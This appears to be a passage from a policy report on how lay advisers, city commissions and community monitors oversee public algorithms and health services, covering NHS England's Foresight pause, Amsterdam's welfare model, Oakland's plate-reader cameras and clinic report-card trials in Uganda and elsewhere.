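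The new group includes NHS England staff and independent members, some of whom are lay advisers. Two of the eight members at the June meeting were lay advisers. A meeting needs at least five members, including three independent and two from NHS England, but the rule quoted in the minutes does not require any of them to be a lay adviser.

Members see detailed applications, including the legal basis, privacy notices and plans for involving patients. At the June meeting they declined to support a study of heart valve patients for the time being. One reason was that the papers described it as research in one place and as service evaluation in another, and only research would need ethical review. They also did not support a study of deaths among former professional footballers, and they invited the applicants in both cases to return. Their advice went to the NHS England official responsible for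 information risk, who was free to reject it.

The history of that one application suggests that the advice has some effect. The application came from Our Future Health, a large research programme that recruits volunteers, and the old and new groups had discussed it at 16 earlier meetings. By June 2025, NHS England and the applicant had dealt with most of the points the group had raised in January. One point remained open because NHS England had replied without saying whether it had a legal basis for using the programme's returned letters to update its own patient records. The advisers seem to get many corrections to an application, but they can't compel the agency to explain its own conduct.

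One lay adviser declared that she had been paid to provide training courses for Our Future Health. The group agreed that she could still take part in the discussion. A rule barring members with financial ties would have kept her out of it.

The minutes generally report the group's view as a whole, so they can't show how much of its influence comes from lay advisers and how much from specialists in ethics, statistics and data protection. The group advises on the release of data, so it would not normally see a sepsis alert that a hospital bought from a company and ran on its own records. The group was still meeting and giving advice in April 2026, according to later minutes from NHS England (2026).

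### The pause of Foresight

The most prominent halt of an NHS AI project began outside the advisory group. Foresight is a generative model that learns from people's medical histories to predict what will happen to them next. Researchers at two London universities trained it on records from about 57 million people in England, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The British Heart Foundation reported in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that the researchers hoped the model could show where early treatment might save lives.

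The records included data from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold most patients' long-term records. NHS England had collected these data for COVID-19 research. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, describes how the project got access to the data. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, had permission for a broad project on heart disease and COVID-19, and its own board approved smaller projects within it.

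| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The broad project on heart disease and COVID-19 began | HDR UK and universities, with access from the NHS |
| 2023 | Foresight began as a smaller project within it | Researchers, through HDR UK's approval process |
| May 2025 | The public learned of the model through a press release | HDR UK and its partners |
| Early June 2025 | A committee of GPs called for a pause | The two main doctors' organisations |
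| June 2025 | Foresight stopped, and the separate approval process ended | NHS England |
| 12 June 2025 | Most of the other projects awaiting a start failed to win support | The Advisory Group for Data |
| July 2025 | medConfidential set out its complaint about the project | A campaign group |

Doctors' organisations had the most visible influence. The committee represented the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). David Wrigley of the British Medical Association told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that its members had not known anyone was using the COVID-19 data to train an AI model. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports the same objection. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the project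 while its data protection officer carried out a review.

GPs could apply this pressure partly because of their legal position. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, pointed out in an RCGP statement (2025) that GPs are data controllers, legally responsible for how others use their patients' records. NHS England had also promised an extra review by doctors' representatives whenever a project used GP data. medConfidential found no sign in the published minutes that Foresight had received this review.

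Patients had no comparable position. They can normally opt out of having their confidential records used for research and planning, but according to the campaign group medConfidential, NHS England did not apply that choice to the pandemic data. The group also disputes that removing names made the records anonymous. For example, a woman with three or more children would probably have a unique combination of birth dates in her record, and anyone who recognised it could find the rest of her medical history. The project's main protection was that researchers worked inside a secure NHS system, and NHS England had refused to let the model leave it.

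Lay people had been involved in approving Foresight. The press release, as the campaign group medConfidential quotes it, mentions a public contributor "involved in reviewing and approving this project". HDR UK's board could approve a project, attach conditions or refuse it. If public contributors shared in those decisions, they had more formal power than the patients at Stanford. It is unclear how many there were, whether they could vote, or whether anyone had told them about the limits on the GP data. HDR UK's role is also disputed. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential reports that HDR UK told the ICO it had made no decisions about access, and argues that a later paper on Foresight contradicts this.

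The Advisory Group for Data, which includes lay advisers, had apparently never reviewed Foresight before the announcement. When NHS England sent the group the other projects HDR UK had approved, it declined to support most of them. This suggests that HDR UK's process was less strict, though none of those projects was Foresight, and specialists reviewed them alongside the lay advisers. A community board could be bypassed in the same way if a hospital treated a new AI tool as part of something the board had approved years earlier. Its approvals should name the permitted uses, so that any new use needs a new vote.

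It is unclear whether the regulator, the ICO, has made a ruling. Its public log (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025) shows that somebody requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and that the ICO withheld some of the information in September 2025.

The pause did not take a working tool away from patients, because Foresight was still a research project. Patients may have lost the chance of a useful tool later, but nobody can yet estimate how large that loss is. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) says that a 2026 paper on the model contains no results, because the researchers had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. If that is right, the optimistic announcement of May 2025 had no published evidence behind it.

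A July 2026 copy of NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still describes the project as paused. medConfidential says the researchers have not submitted it for approval and the investigation's report does not seem to be public. The precautionary pause has therefore lasted more than a year, and patients still don't know what the investigators found or what would have to change before work could restart.

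## City boards that review public algorithms: Amsterdam, Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County

Hospital panels leave few records of what managers did with patients' advice. City governments leave more because they vote in public, publish minutes and must answer requests for documents. Disputes in Amsterdam, Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show what officials did when residents objected to an algorithm. They concern welfare, policing and child protection, so they can't show how patients would fare if a board switched off a sepsis alert. But they are among the few documented tests of lay review of algorithms, and Oakland law requires such review.

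| Place | System | Who reviewed it | Their power | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | A model that picked welfare applications for investigation | A council of citizens and interest groups | Advice | Tested it against the council's advice, then dropped it |
| Oakland | Licence plate cameras | A commission of civilian volunteers | Advice that the city council must consider before it votes | Approved an expansion that the commission opposed, with added safeguards |
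| Detroit | Facial recognition for the police | Residents who spoke at public hearings | Comment | Extended the contract, then passed a law on later purchases |
| Allegheny County | A risk score for calls about child abuse and neglect | Staff, service providers and advocacy groups | Comment | Launched it in 2016 |

### Amsterdam's welfare model

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can ask for bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to make this decision instead of the caseworker. It worked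 much like a care-allocation score, except that a high score led to an investigation instead of extra help.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The finished model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would decide the claim.

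The Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare. It had up to 15 members, both citizens (some of them on benefits) and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that the model threatened applicants' fundamental rights, that treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also called the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

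At a fraud rate of 3%, about 97 of every 100 applications the software scored would not be fraudulent. Caseworkers already looked at every application, so the fraud rate matters less than whether the software would send fewer honest people to investigators than the caseworkers did.

The developers used the council's advice to improve the model, cutting the number of variables and removing age, among others. Smart Check did not use nationality or gender either, yet a test in May 2022 found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. In training, the team then gave less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more to those of Western applicants who had. After that, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants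 at equal rates.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The journalists report that Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. They also report that bias had returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In its own summary on openresearch.amsterdam, however, the city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

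The journalists' account deserves more weight because they obtained several versions of the model, along with data on real applicants, and ran their own analysis, while the city's summary gives no figures. Both accounts agree that the project ended because the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped Smart Check in late November 2023, and the elected city council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024. (The city's summary dates the presentation of the final evaluation to February 2023, but that was before the pilot began, so the correct date must be February 2024.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It discontinued the Participation Council in 2024, for reasons not given in its summary.

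### How much did the advice achieve?

The Participation Council clearly changed the model's inputs, since the city and the journalists both trace the removal of variables to its advice. The council also asked the city to stop, but the pilot began about a year later. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The council's part in the final decision is harder to judge. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, so the pilot's results seem to have been decisive. The project team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, and might have got them if the results had been better. Groot Wassink also expected criticism from other parties, and the council's objection may have added to that pressure. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city on its algorithms, may have added to it too when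 he recommended ending the project a few weeks before the decision. Dutch politicians also had reason to be careful because the national government had fallen in 2021 over a scandal in which an algorithm helped wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud.

The council was right to warn about discrimination, but the decision to stop the model sent applicants back to a process that was also biased. While training the model, the city had also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that the council had always said the existing process discriminated. The city promised a report on human bias, then postponed it several times. If the city had followed the council's advice in March 2022, it might never have measured the caseworkers' bias. A health board that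 wants to stop a care-allocation score should ask for the same test of the staff who would replace it.

### Oakland's commission has the law behind it

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes how Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre linked to the city's port. A later ordinance covers surveillance technology in general. Before approving a new system, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation and determine that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are protected. City departments must also report on each technology every year, and the council decides whether the city can keep using it.

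Review is compulsory in Oakland, but the commission's recommendation isn't binding. Politicians have to vote in public after hearing from the commission, so overruling it carries at least some political risk. In Amsterdam, officials consulted the Participation Council and continued the pilot without a vote by elected politicians.

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large member and one for the mayor. The politicians it advises therefore probably have a say in who sits on it. Two seats were vacant in September 2025, according to the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

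The commission's members are volunteers with no full-time staff to collect information from city departments. In 2021 Secure Justice, a privacy group, alleged in a lawsuit that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by not giving the commission documents it had asked for.

### The licence plate cameras

The commission's hardest recent case concerned cameras made by Flock Safety, a private company, that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. The police compare the plates with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Oakland has used about 290 of these cameras since 2024 through an agreement with the California Highway Patrol. In 2025 Oakland's police asked for their own two-year contract, which would also provide 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and connect cameras that residents and businesses volunteered. The City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety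 Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement* capped the cost at $2,252,500 and included a request that the council waive competitive bidding.

Opponents feared that federal immigration officers would get the data, despite state and city laws against sharing it with them. The police argued that the cameras prevented crime, reporting that carjackings had fallen from 40 a month before July 2024 to 24 a month since the cameras arrived. Local News Matters pointed out that the city's violence prevention programme may also have helped, and the city had no comparison area without cameras. In a 2020 memo, the police had put the share of scanned plates that matched a vehicle of interest below 0.1%. The commission therefore had to decide without a good estimate of the cameras' benefit or any way to measure the privacy risk.

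In October 2025 the commission voted 4 to 2 against the proposal. Members Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart resigned soon afterwards, saying that both the commission and the city council were increasingly emphasizing mass surveillance. Hofer, a former chair, then sued the city. According to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025), he alleged that the police had not followed their own rules for keeping the data from out-of-state agencies.

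The proposal failed in the council's Public Safety Committee on 18 November, on a 2 to 2 vote. Piedmont Exedra reports that the Rules and Legislation Committee then sent it straight to the full council, which approved it 7 to 1 on 16 December after hearing from 145 members of the public. Observers had expected an amended version to return to the Public Safety Committee.

The council had added safeguards by then. Amendments by Rowena Brown and Charlene Wang strengthened the ban on sharing data with other states and required five independent audits over the two years. Particle News instead describes the audits as quarterly, and it also lists a "two-key" approval for any new data sharing and a new call for bids within 18 months. The council approved financial penalties for data breaches, which the City of Berkeley (2026) copied in its own negotiations with Flock.

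Brown, who helped write the safeguards, voted against the proposal in committee and for the amended version a month later. Her change of position suggests that the opposition won the safeguards. The commission was only part of that opposition. More than 100 people had signed up to speak at the committee meeting, most of them against the contract, and Hofer had filed his lawsuit the day before. But the commission's vote gave the other opponents an official finding, which many residents cited in their written comments to the council.

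### An unsigned contract and a different commission

The council's approval only permitted city officials to sign the contract, and eleven months later they had not signed it. *Flock cameras roll even though Oakland has yet to sign contract* (Urbach, November 2026) reported that neither the city nor Flock would explain why. The cameras are still running. A local blogger who follows the council, interviewed for *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026), guessed that the police were relying on the older agreement with the Highway Patrol and that the city might be waiting for the outcome of litigation.

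Because of the delay, the police hadn't installed the extra cameras by August 2026, so the commission had in effect got part of what it wanted. But the safeguards are in the unsigned contract, so they don't bind Flock, and the existing cameras recorded about 638 million plates in 2025. When a hospital promises changes in return for a board's consent, the consent should take effect only once the changes are in force.

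The commission was more supportive in June 2026, when it voted 5 to 0 to forward the police's yearly report on the plate readers with a favourable recommendation. It found that the benefits outweighed the costs, according to minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). It also supported letting the police share plate data with two other city departments in cases of illegal dumping. The question differed from the one in October because the report covered cameras already in use. Turnover may also explain some of the change, since only three of the five people who voted had served in September 2025, and four of the seven members from that time had left.

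The commission's quorum is also five members, so a single absence would have prevented the June vote. The draft minutes record no discussion of the unsigned contract. A month later, the commission was due to hear a report on allegations that two regional intelligence networks had broken state law by gaining access to Flock data.

Other Californian cities went further in 2026, though elected politicians and police chiefs made the key decisions. San Diego's council must review the city's surveillance technologies every year. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that in November the council voted unanimously to withdraw the police department's authority to use Flock, five months after a majority had voted to continue. The vote followed news that police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim.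 The police denied any misuse and said the cameras had helped solve 941 cases since 2023.

Yearly renewal gave San Diego's politicians a chance to change their minds, but the cameras stayed up because they are tied to a separate street light contract and the city still had to negotiate their removal. In July, the Los Angeles police commission, which oversees the department, approved a suspension of Flock cameras, three days after the police had stopped working with the company when their contract ran out (KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026)). The commission also endorsed a recommendation to require its approval for all future plate reader contracts, whatever their cost. If the police adopt it, the commission will be able to refuse a contract before anyone signs it.

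### Detroit's emergency exception

Detroit had no such law when its police bought facial recognition software in 2017. Pandey and Saxena report that the police signed the contract without public input or a city council vote and connected the software to Project Green Light, a network of surveillance cameras. Civil rights groups campaigned against the software for years. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that the technology was racially biased and that Detroit was using it on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway. One member, James Tate, argued that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

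The campaign led to an ordinance in 2021, four years after the police bought the software. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. But the police can continue or expand surveillance without that vote in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council approves the exception in closed session. Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy. Pandey and Saxena give no example of the police using the exception, so its practical effect is uncertain. They write that Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency clause.

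### Who counted as the community in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to a child when somebody calls the county's child welfare hotline. The county has described community engagement as a priority and counts six meetings about the project. Its named stakeholders were staff, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the families whose records the tool uses took part.

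Allegheny County could truthfully say it had consulted "the community" because it defined the term to include professionals who work with poor families. A hospital could make the same claim after inviting charities and patient liaison staff to discuss a sepsis alert.

The content of the meetings also mattered. Presenters assured people that the tool would use only data the county already held. Some families in a separate 2019 study had the more basic objection that the software treated poverty as a sign of danger to a child. An ethics review for the county said it was hard to imagine an argument against using the most accurate instrument available. By that reasoning, the biased care-allocation score would also have passed, because it predicted costs accurately.

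Call screeners, who could disagree with the tool's score, reduced its racial disparity. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the share of calls the county investigated. With screeners making the decisions, the disparity was 9%.

### Do official records leave out the demand to stop?

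Pandey and Saxena use the three American cases to explain why agencies so often consult people and then change little. They call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's idea that governments simplify the world into records they can administer. An agency has to document participation to get credit for it, and it chooses the categories for its records before anyone speaks. A hospital's feedback form, for example, might have one box for privacy concerns and another for suggested improvements. A patient who thinks the hospital shouldn't buy the software at all has nowhere to say so. On this theory, better facilitators and more meetings won't help, because the form leaves out the objection that would limit the hospital most.

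The study covers 22 documents, eight from Allegheny County and seven each from Detroit and Oakland. They include contracts, policies, evaluations, ordinances and a few texts by community groups. Pandey and Saxena coded each document for who speaks in it, the words used for residents' input and for official decisions, where residents' views appear, and what is missing. They conclude that the demands that would have constrained officials most, including demands not to deploy a system, are "systematically absent from every official record".

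That conclusion is too strong even for their own cases. Their source for the Detroit testimony is a local radio station's report of the council meeting, not the council's minutes, and the report quotes Petty's objection. They list "opposition to contract renewal" as documented in Detroit and the demand for non-deployment as filtered out, but opposing the renewal of a facial recognition contract is very close to asking the city to stop using the software. Their method calls for one document by a community group in each case, yet they list none for Allegheny County. They take the families' objection to the use of poverty from the 2019 study. One of its authors had helped develop the county's tool, so at least one developer knew of the objection by then, three years after the launch.

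The coding also depends heavily on judgement. Both researchers read all the documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they published no measure of how often they agreed. Many of the disagreements concerned what was missing, the category that matters most for their main claim. Documents are a sensible place to look for missing objections, but they can't show why an official acted. James Tate may have ignored Petty's point, or he may have understood it and given more weight to the victims of crime.

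The records from Amsterdam and Oakland are more direct evidence against the conclusion. In its own summary, Amsterdam reports that the Participation Council wanted the city to stop using the algorithm, and explains why. Oakland's agenda page for the camera contract includes dozens of comments urging the council to vote no. Pandey and Saxena could reply that the trap lies in what officials do with comments, not in whether a page stores them, but that claim about influence would need evidence of how officials reached their decisions.

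Amsterdam's developers followed the part of the council's advice that fitted their project, by removing variables, but continued the work the council had asked them to stop. The city's summary credits citizens with a "crucial role" in the model's development, although they had not wanted it developed at all. Similarly, if patients ask a hospital to drop a sepsis alert, the hospital may use their objections to redesign it instead.

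Pandey and Saxena say their argument would be false if even one participatory design process had made officials truly accountable for a deployed public AI system without outside legal authority. Amsterdam comes close but doesn't qualify, because the advice alone didn't stop the model and the alderman acted only after the pilot went poorly.

### Testing the four conditions

Pandey and Saxena argue that Oakland partly escaped the trap because of four conditions:

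- The ordinance contained a binding way to refuse a system before any consultation began.
- The reviewing body was legally independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology, instead of residents having to prove harm.
- The police had to account for its use every year.

These are sensible rules, but there is little evidence that they made the difference. Of the three cases, the study counts only Oakland as a partial success, so anything else that set Oakland apart, such as its well-organised privacy activists, could explain the result equally well. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that local organising created the conditions in the first place.

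Their documents on Oakland end in 2024, so the camera dispute is a new test. All four conditions were in place in 2025, and the council still approved the expansion. The power to issue a binding refusal belongs to the council rather than the commission, so residents can block a technology only by persuading a majority of council members. The conditions led to a public debate and probably better terms, but they didn't give the reviewers control over the technology. The equivalent for a health AI board would be a law that bars a hospital's directors from approving a sepsis alert until they have heard from patients. Such a law would give patients more power than most patient panels have, but much less than a right of consent.

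The study also argues that repeatedly asking people to testify without giving them a proper answer harms them by wearing down their ability to take part in politics. Its main evidence is a remark by Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. One person's remark can't establish a general harm. But two of Oakland's commissioners resigned after winning their vote, partly over the commission's direction, and a board that loses its most determined members will find it harder to object next time.

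Among other remedies, Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish any demands that they not deploy a system. A hospital could do this cheaply by printing each request in the patients' own words, next to a signed reply from the manager who decided on it.

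## Experiments and comparisons: does lay oversight change health services?

The records from Amsterdam and Oakland show what officials did after residents objected, but not what they would have done without the objections. A randomised trial can estimate this better because it introduces lay oversight in places chosen by lottery and compares them with the rest. The best trials of whether ordinary people can hold health providers to account took place around village clinics in Africa and Asia. None involved AI, and the villagers in the Ugandan, Indonesian and Tanzanian trials had no power to give clinic staff orders.

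### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

In Uganda's rural public clinics in the mid-2000s, about half the staff were absent on a typical day, and patients waited more than two hours on average. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) tested whether villagers could improve the clinics by monitoring them. The trial covered 50 clinics and about 5,000 households in nine districts. They randomly assigned half the clinics to the monitoring programme.

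Facilitators from local organisations first presented a report card on the clinic. It covered how many people used the clinic, how often staff were absent and how they treated patients, and it compared the clinic with others and with the national standard. More than 150 villagers then spent two afternoons listing what they wanted to change, while the staff made their own list. Representatives of both groups met to agree on a plan for who would do what, and by when. This process took five days. The villagers then monitored the plan themselves, with a few short follow-up meetings.

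A year later, the death rate among children under five was 26% lower in the communities with the programme than in the others, and the clinics treated 20% more outpatients. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, went back to the same communities after four years and found the death rate was still 23% lower. The facilitators had spent only ten days in each community over that time.

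These are large effects for such a cheap programme, but they depend on a small number of deaths. In planning the follow-up, the researchers assumed 300 child-years per community, or 100 children observed for three years. With that much follow-up and the death rates they found, the 25 comparison communities would have had about 140 deaths and the 25 in the programme about 107. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such totals by about 16 deaths. The gap of 33 is only about twice that, and the ratio is lower if deaths cluster in particular communities.

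Bailey and Mujune (2021), in *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, call the original trial statistically underpowered, meaning too small to measure its effect reliably. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in a small sample. The four-year follow-up makes it less likely that a brief burst of effort explains the result, but it isn't a second test because it studied the same 50 communities.

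In 2007 the research team tested a cheaper version of the programme at 13 of 25 other clinics, with the rest as a comparison group. Villagers and staff held the same meetings but received no report card. The meetings had little effect on the staff's behaviour, the quality of care or child deaths. Both programmes produced about the same number of planned actions, but villagers who had seen a report card chose problems that staff or patients could fix, such as absence and opening hours. Villagers without one mostly asked the government or charities for more support.

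Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues suggest that villagers who had no figures couldn't tell which failures were the staff's fault. The cheaper trial had a good chance of detecting a fall in child deaths only if it was very large, about 40%, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It still supports giving a health AI board local results before asking for its opinion.

### Larger trials, smaller effects

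In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) copied the report-card programme as closely as they could and tested it on a much larger scale. Their main comparison covers 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 households. The 376 clinics in the summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, include some that received only part of the programme. The programme began in 2014. Community meetings drew about 100 people on average, and facilitators returned every six months.

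After 20 months, care was slightly better. Patients were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have had privacy during their last examination and 2.3 points more likely to have had their diagnosis clearly explained. Clinics were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs, possibly because staff ordered supplies on time or stole less. In the survey, 88% of households named health workers selling drugs on the side as an important cause of poor service.

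A combined score for the quality of care rose by 0.07 standard deviations; researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a weak effect. Patients were also a little more satisfied. But they didn't use the clinics more, their children were no healthier, and no fewer children died. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects on these outcomes.

The villagers also didn't seem to monitor the clinics any more than before. Raffler and colleagues conclude that staff reacted to the programme itself, not to pressure from patients. Bailey and Mujune question how the trial measured monitoring. (Bailey worked at GOAL Uganda, which coordinated the programme.) The household survey asked whether people went to village meetings, whether those meetings discussed the clinic, and whether the community would find out about a lazy or absent health worker. The survey could easily miss a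 villager who complained privately to a nurse. This weakens the finding about monitoring, but not the finding about child deaths.

*Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2021) reports on a related programme, Transparency for Development, in Indonesia and Tanzania. In each country, 100 villages got the programme and 100 did not. A facilitator gave 15 or 16 villagers information about local care for pregnant women and babies, and helped them decide what to do about it. The group met six times over about three months, once with the wider community. It received no money or authority.

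Eighteen months after the programme ended, the researchers surveyed about 6,000 recent mothers in each country. They found no significant effect on the use or content of care, babies' growth or civic participation. Villagers had planned 1,139 activities, and in 87% of communities they said they had completed at least one by the last meeting. But when the researchers asked again a year and a half later, participants in only 35% of communities could name a specific improvement.

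Arkedis and colleagues' main explanation is that too many steps lay between a plan and better care. Suppose a group persuades a clinic to stock a missing drug. The clinic then has to keep ordering it, and pregnant women have to hear about it and come in time to use it. If any of these steps fails, the survey will show no benefit.

The programme was also a rather weak test of holding providers to account. In nearly all communities, participants planned to change their neighbours' knowledge or attitudes, for example by telling pregnant women to give birth in a clinic. Participants in only 36% of communities planned to improve staff's attitude or effort, or patients' trust in staff.

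### Why did the first trial do so much better?

Raffler and colleagues suspect that such programmes work best where health is worst. They compare six trials, including one in Sierra Leone and one in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh:

| Place and starting year | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births at the start | Did more people use clinics? | Did care improve? | Did fewer children die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
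| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2016 | 78 | Yes | Not reported | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | Slightly | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |

(The Indian result is unclear because the article by Raffler and colleagues credits that trial with fewer child deaths in one place and lists no effect in another.)

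Persuading sick people to go to a clinic can save lives where many children die and few of the sick already go, but there is less to gain once most of them do. Within the 2014 Ugandan trial, too, child deaths fell significantly in the areas that had the highest death rates at the start. But the six places differ in many other ways, and at least one condition in Uganda doesn't fit this explanation. Unannounced visits before the later programme found only 29% of staff present, which is worse than in the first trial. The programme did not measurably improve attendance, even though there was plenty of room to improve and absence is the failure villagers can see most easily.

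The later programme may have been weaker in practice, since fewer than 20% of households in its villages had heard of the meetings eight months after it started. But the first programme's meetings directly reached only about 6% of households, so low turnout is not a convincing explanation. The contents of the report cards may matter more. The first cards reported staff absence, while Raffler and colleagues describe theirs as covering patients' rights, clinic use and patients' opinions of the clinic. Knowing how often a nurse is absent gives villagers more to confront the nurse with than knowing that satisfaction is below the district average.

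Raffler and colleagues also point to the lack of sanctions. A Ugandan clinic's management committee is supposed to monitor it but can't punish anyone. The next office up can reprimand staff, and only the district can suspend or dismiss them. Villagers may see little point in monitoring a nurse if there will be no consequences, particularly when the nurse can blame the government for shortages. This can't by itself explain the difference between the two Ugandan trials, because villagers couldn't punish staff in the first one either. It may explain why success was hard to repeat.

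Some evidence suggests that sanctions help. The later programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who could discipline staff, attended the meetings. But the officials chose which meetings to attend and may have gone to places that were already improving. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues describe a Kenyan school experiment that trained parents' committees to assess teachers and gave them a say in whether to renew the teachers' contracts. Pupils learned more, but the parents got the training and the influence together, so the result can't show which mattered.

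Atiku, Okoh and Olakotan (2026), in *The Contingent Payoff of Transparency*, reviewed 49 studies and concluded that publishing information improves health services only if citizens can take part effectively or the state can impose penalties. That is plausible, but the studies fit this pattern less well than their classification suggests. They count the Indonesian and Tanzanian trial as information only, although the villagers met repeatedly and acted on their plans. They blame other failures on participants' lack of authority, but the villagers in the first Ugandan trial, one of the review's main successes, also lacked authority. Public meetings elsewhere in Uganda got the review's highest rating for participation but had no significant effect on services.

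The simplest explanation is that the first trial overestimated the effect, and none of the others rules this out. The Sierra Leone result is the best reason to think that some of the effect was real.

### Brazil's health councils

Brazil gives patients much more formal power than these villagers had. Under Law 8.142 of 1990, permanent health councils have decision-making authority at the municipal, state and national levels. Service users hold half the seats, and health workers, service providers and government share the rest. The councils help set health policy and supervise how governments carry it out, including spending, so a council could plausibly claim a say over a city's purchase of a score for allocating care.

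Users hold half the seats, one vote short of a majority, so they need an ally to win a contested vote even when all of them attend. The law also requires the head of government at each level to ratify the council's decisions, so a hostile mayor can stall a decision by not signing it. Because user seats go to organisations, such as neighbourhood associations and patient groups, a mayor can also gain influence over a council by funding the right ones, and a council captured this way would not use the legal powers it still has against the mayor.

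The councils' effect is hard to measure. Municipalities need a council to receive federal health money, so there is no good comparison group without councils, and research on American health centre boards has the same problem. Researchers can compare active councils with passive ones, but active councils are more likely in towns with strong civic groups, competent officials or a mayor who cares about health, any of which could reduce infant deaths without the council's help. The comparison can also understate the councils' effect if residents organise because their health service is bad.

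Participatory budgeting, another Brazilian institution, is easier to study because cities choose whether to adopt it. Residents help decide how the city spends part of its money. Atiku and colleagues cite Gonçalves, who associates it with 5% to 10% lower infant and child mortality, and Touchton and Wampler, who estimate the reduction in infant mortality at roughly 23%. Cities with participatory budgeting also spent modestly more on health and sanitation. These results suggest that residents with some control over money can change what a city buys, but they are limited evidence about health councils, which have different members and powers.

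Both studies track the same cities over time. This removes the effect of permanent differences between cities, such as location, but not the effect of other changes that coincide with participatory budgeting. A newly elected mayor might introduce it and hire more family doctors in the same year. Brazil was also expanding its Family Health Strategy, a national programme of local primary care, and *Associations between primary healthcare and infant health outcomes* reports that many studies link that expansion to fewer infant deaths.

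Infant mortality was falling across Brazil anyway. According to *Brazil’s more doctors programme and infant health outcomes*, the average municipal rate dropped from 16.5 to 12.4 between 2007 and 2018. This fall of about 25% is slightly more than the larger of the two estimates for participatory budgeting, so researchers have to separate the national trend from the effect of any local institution.

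A trial in Burundi avoided the selection problem by using a lottery to decide which clinic committees received training. Atiku and colleagues report that the trained committees became better organised, but that patients didn't use the clinics more or get measurably better care. In the group whose committees also received performance information, more chief nurses left their posts, possibly because the committees put pressure on them.

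### A missing nurse and a missed diagnosis

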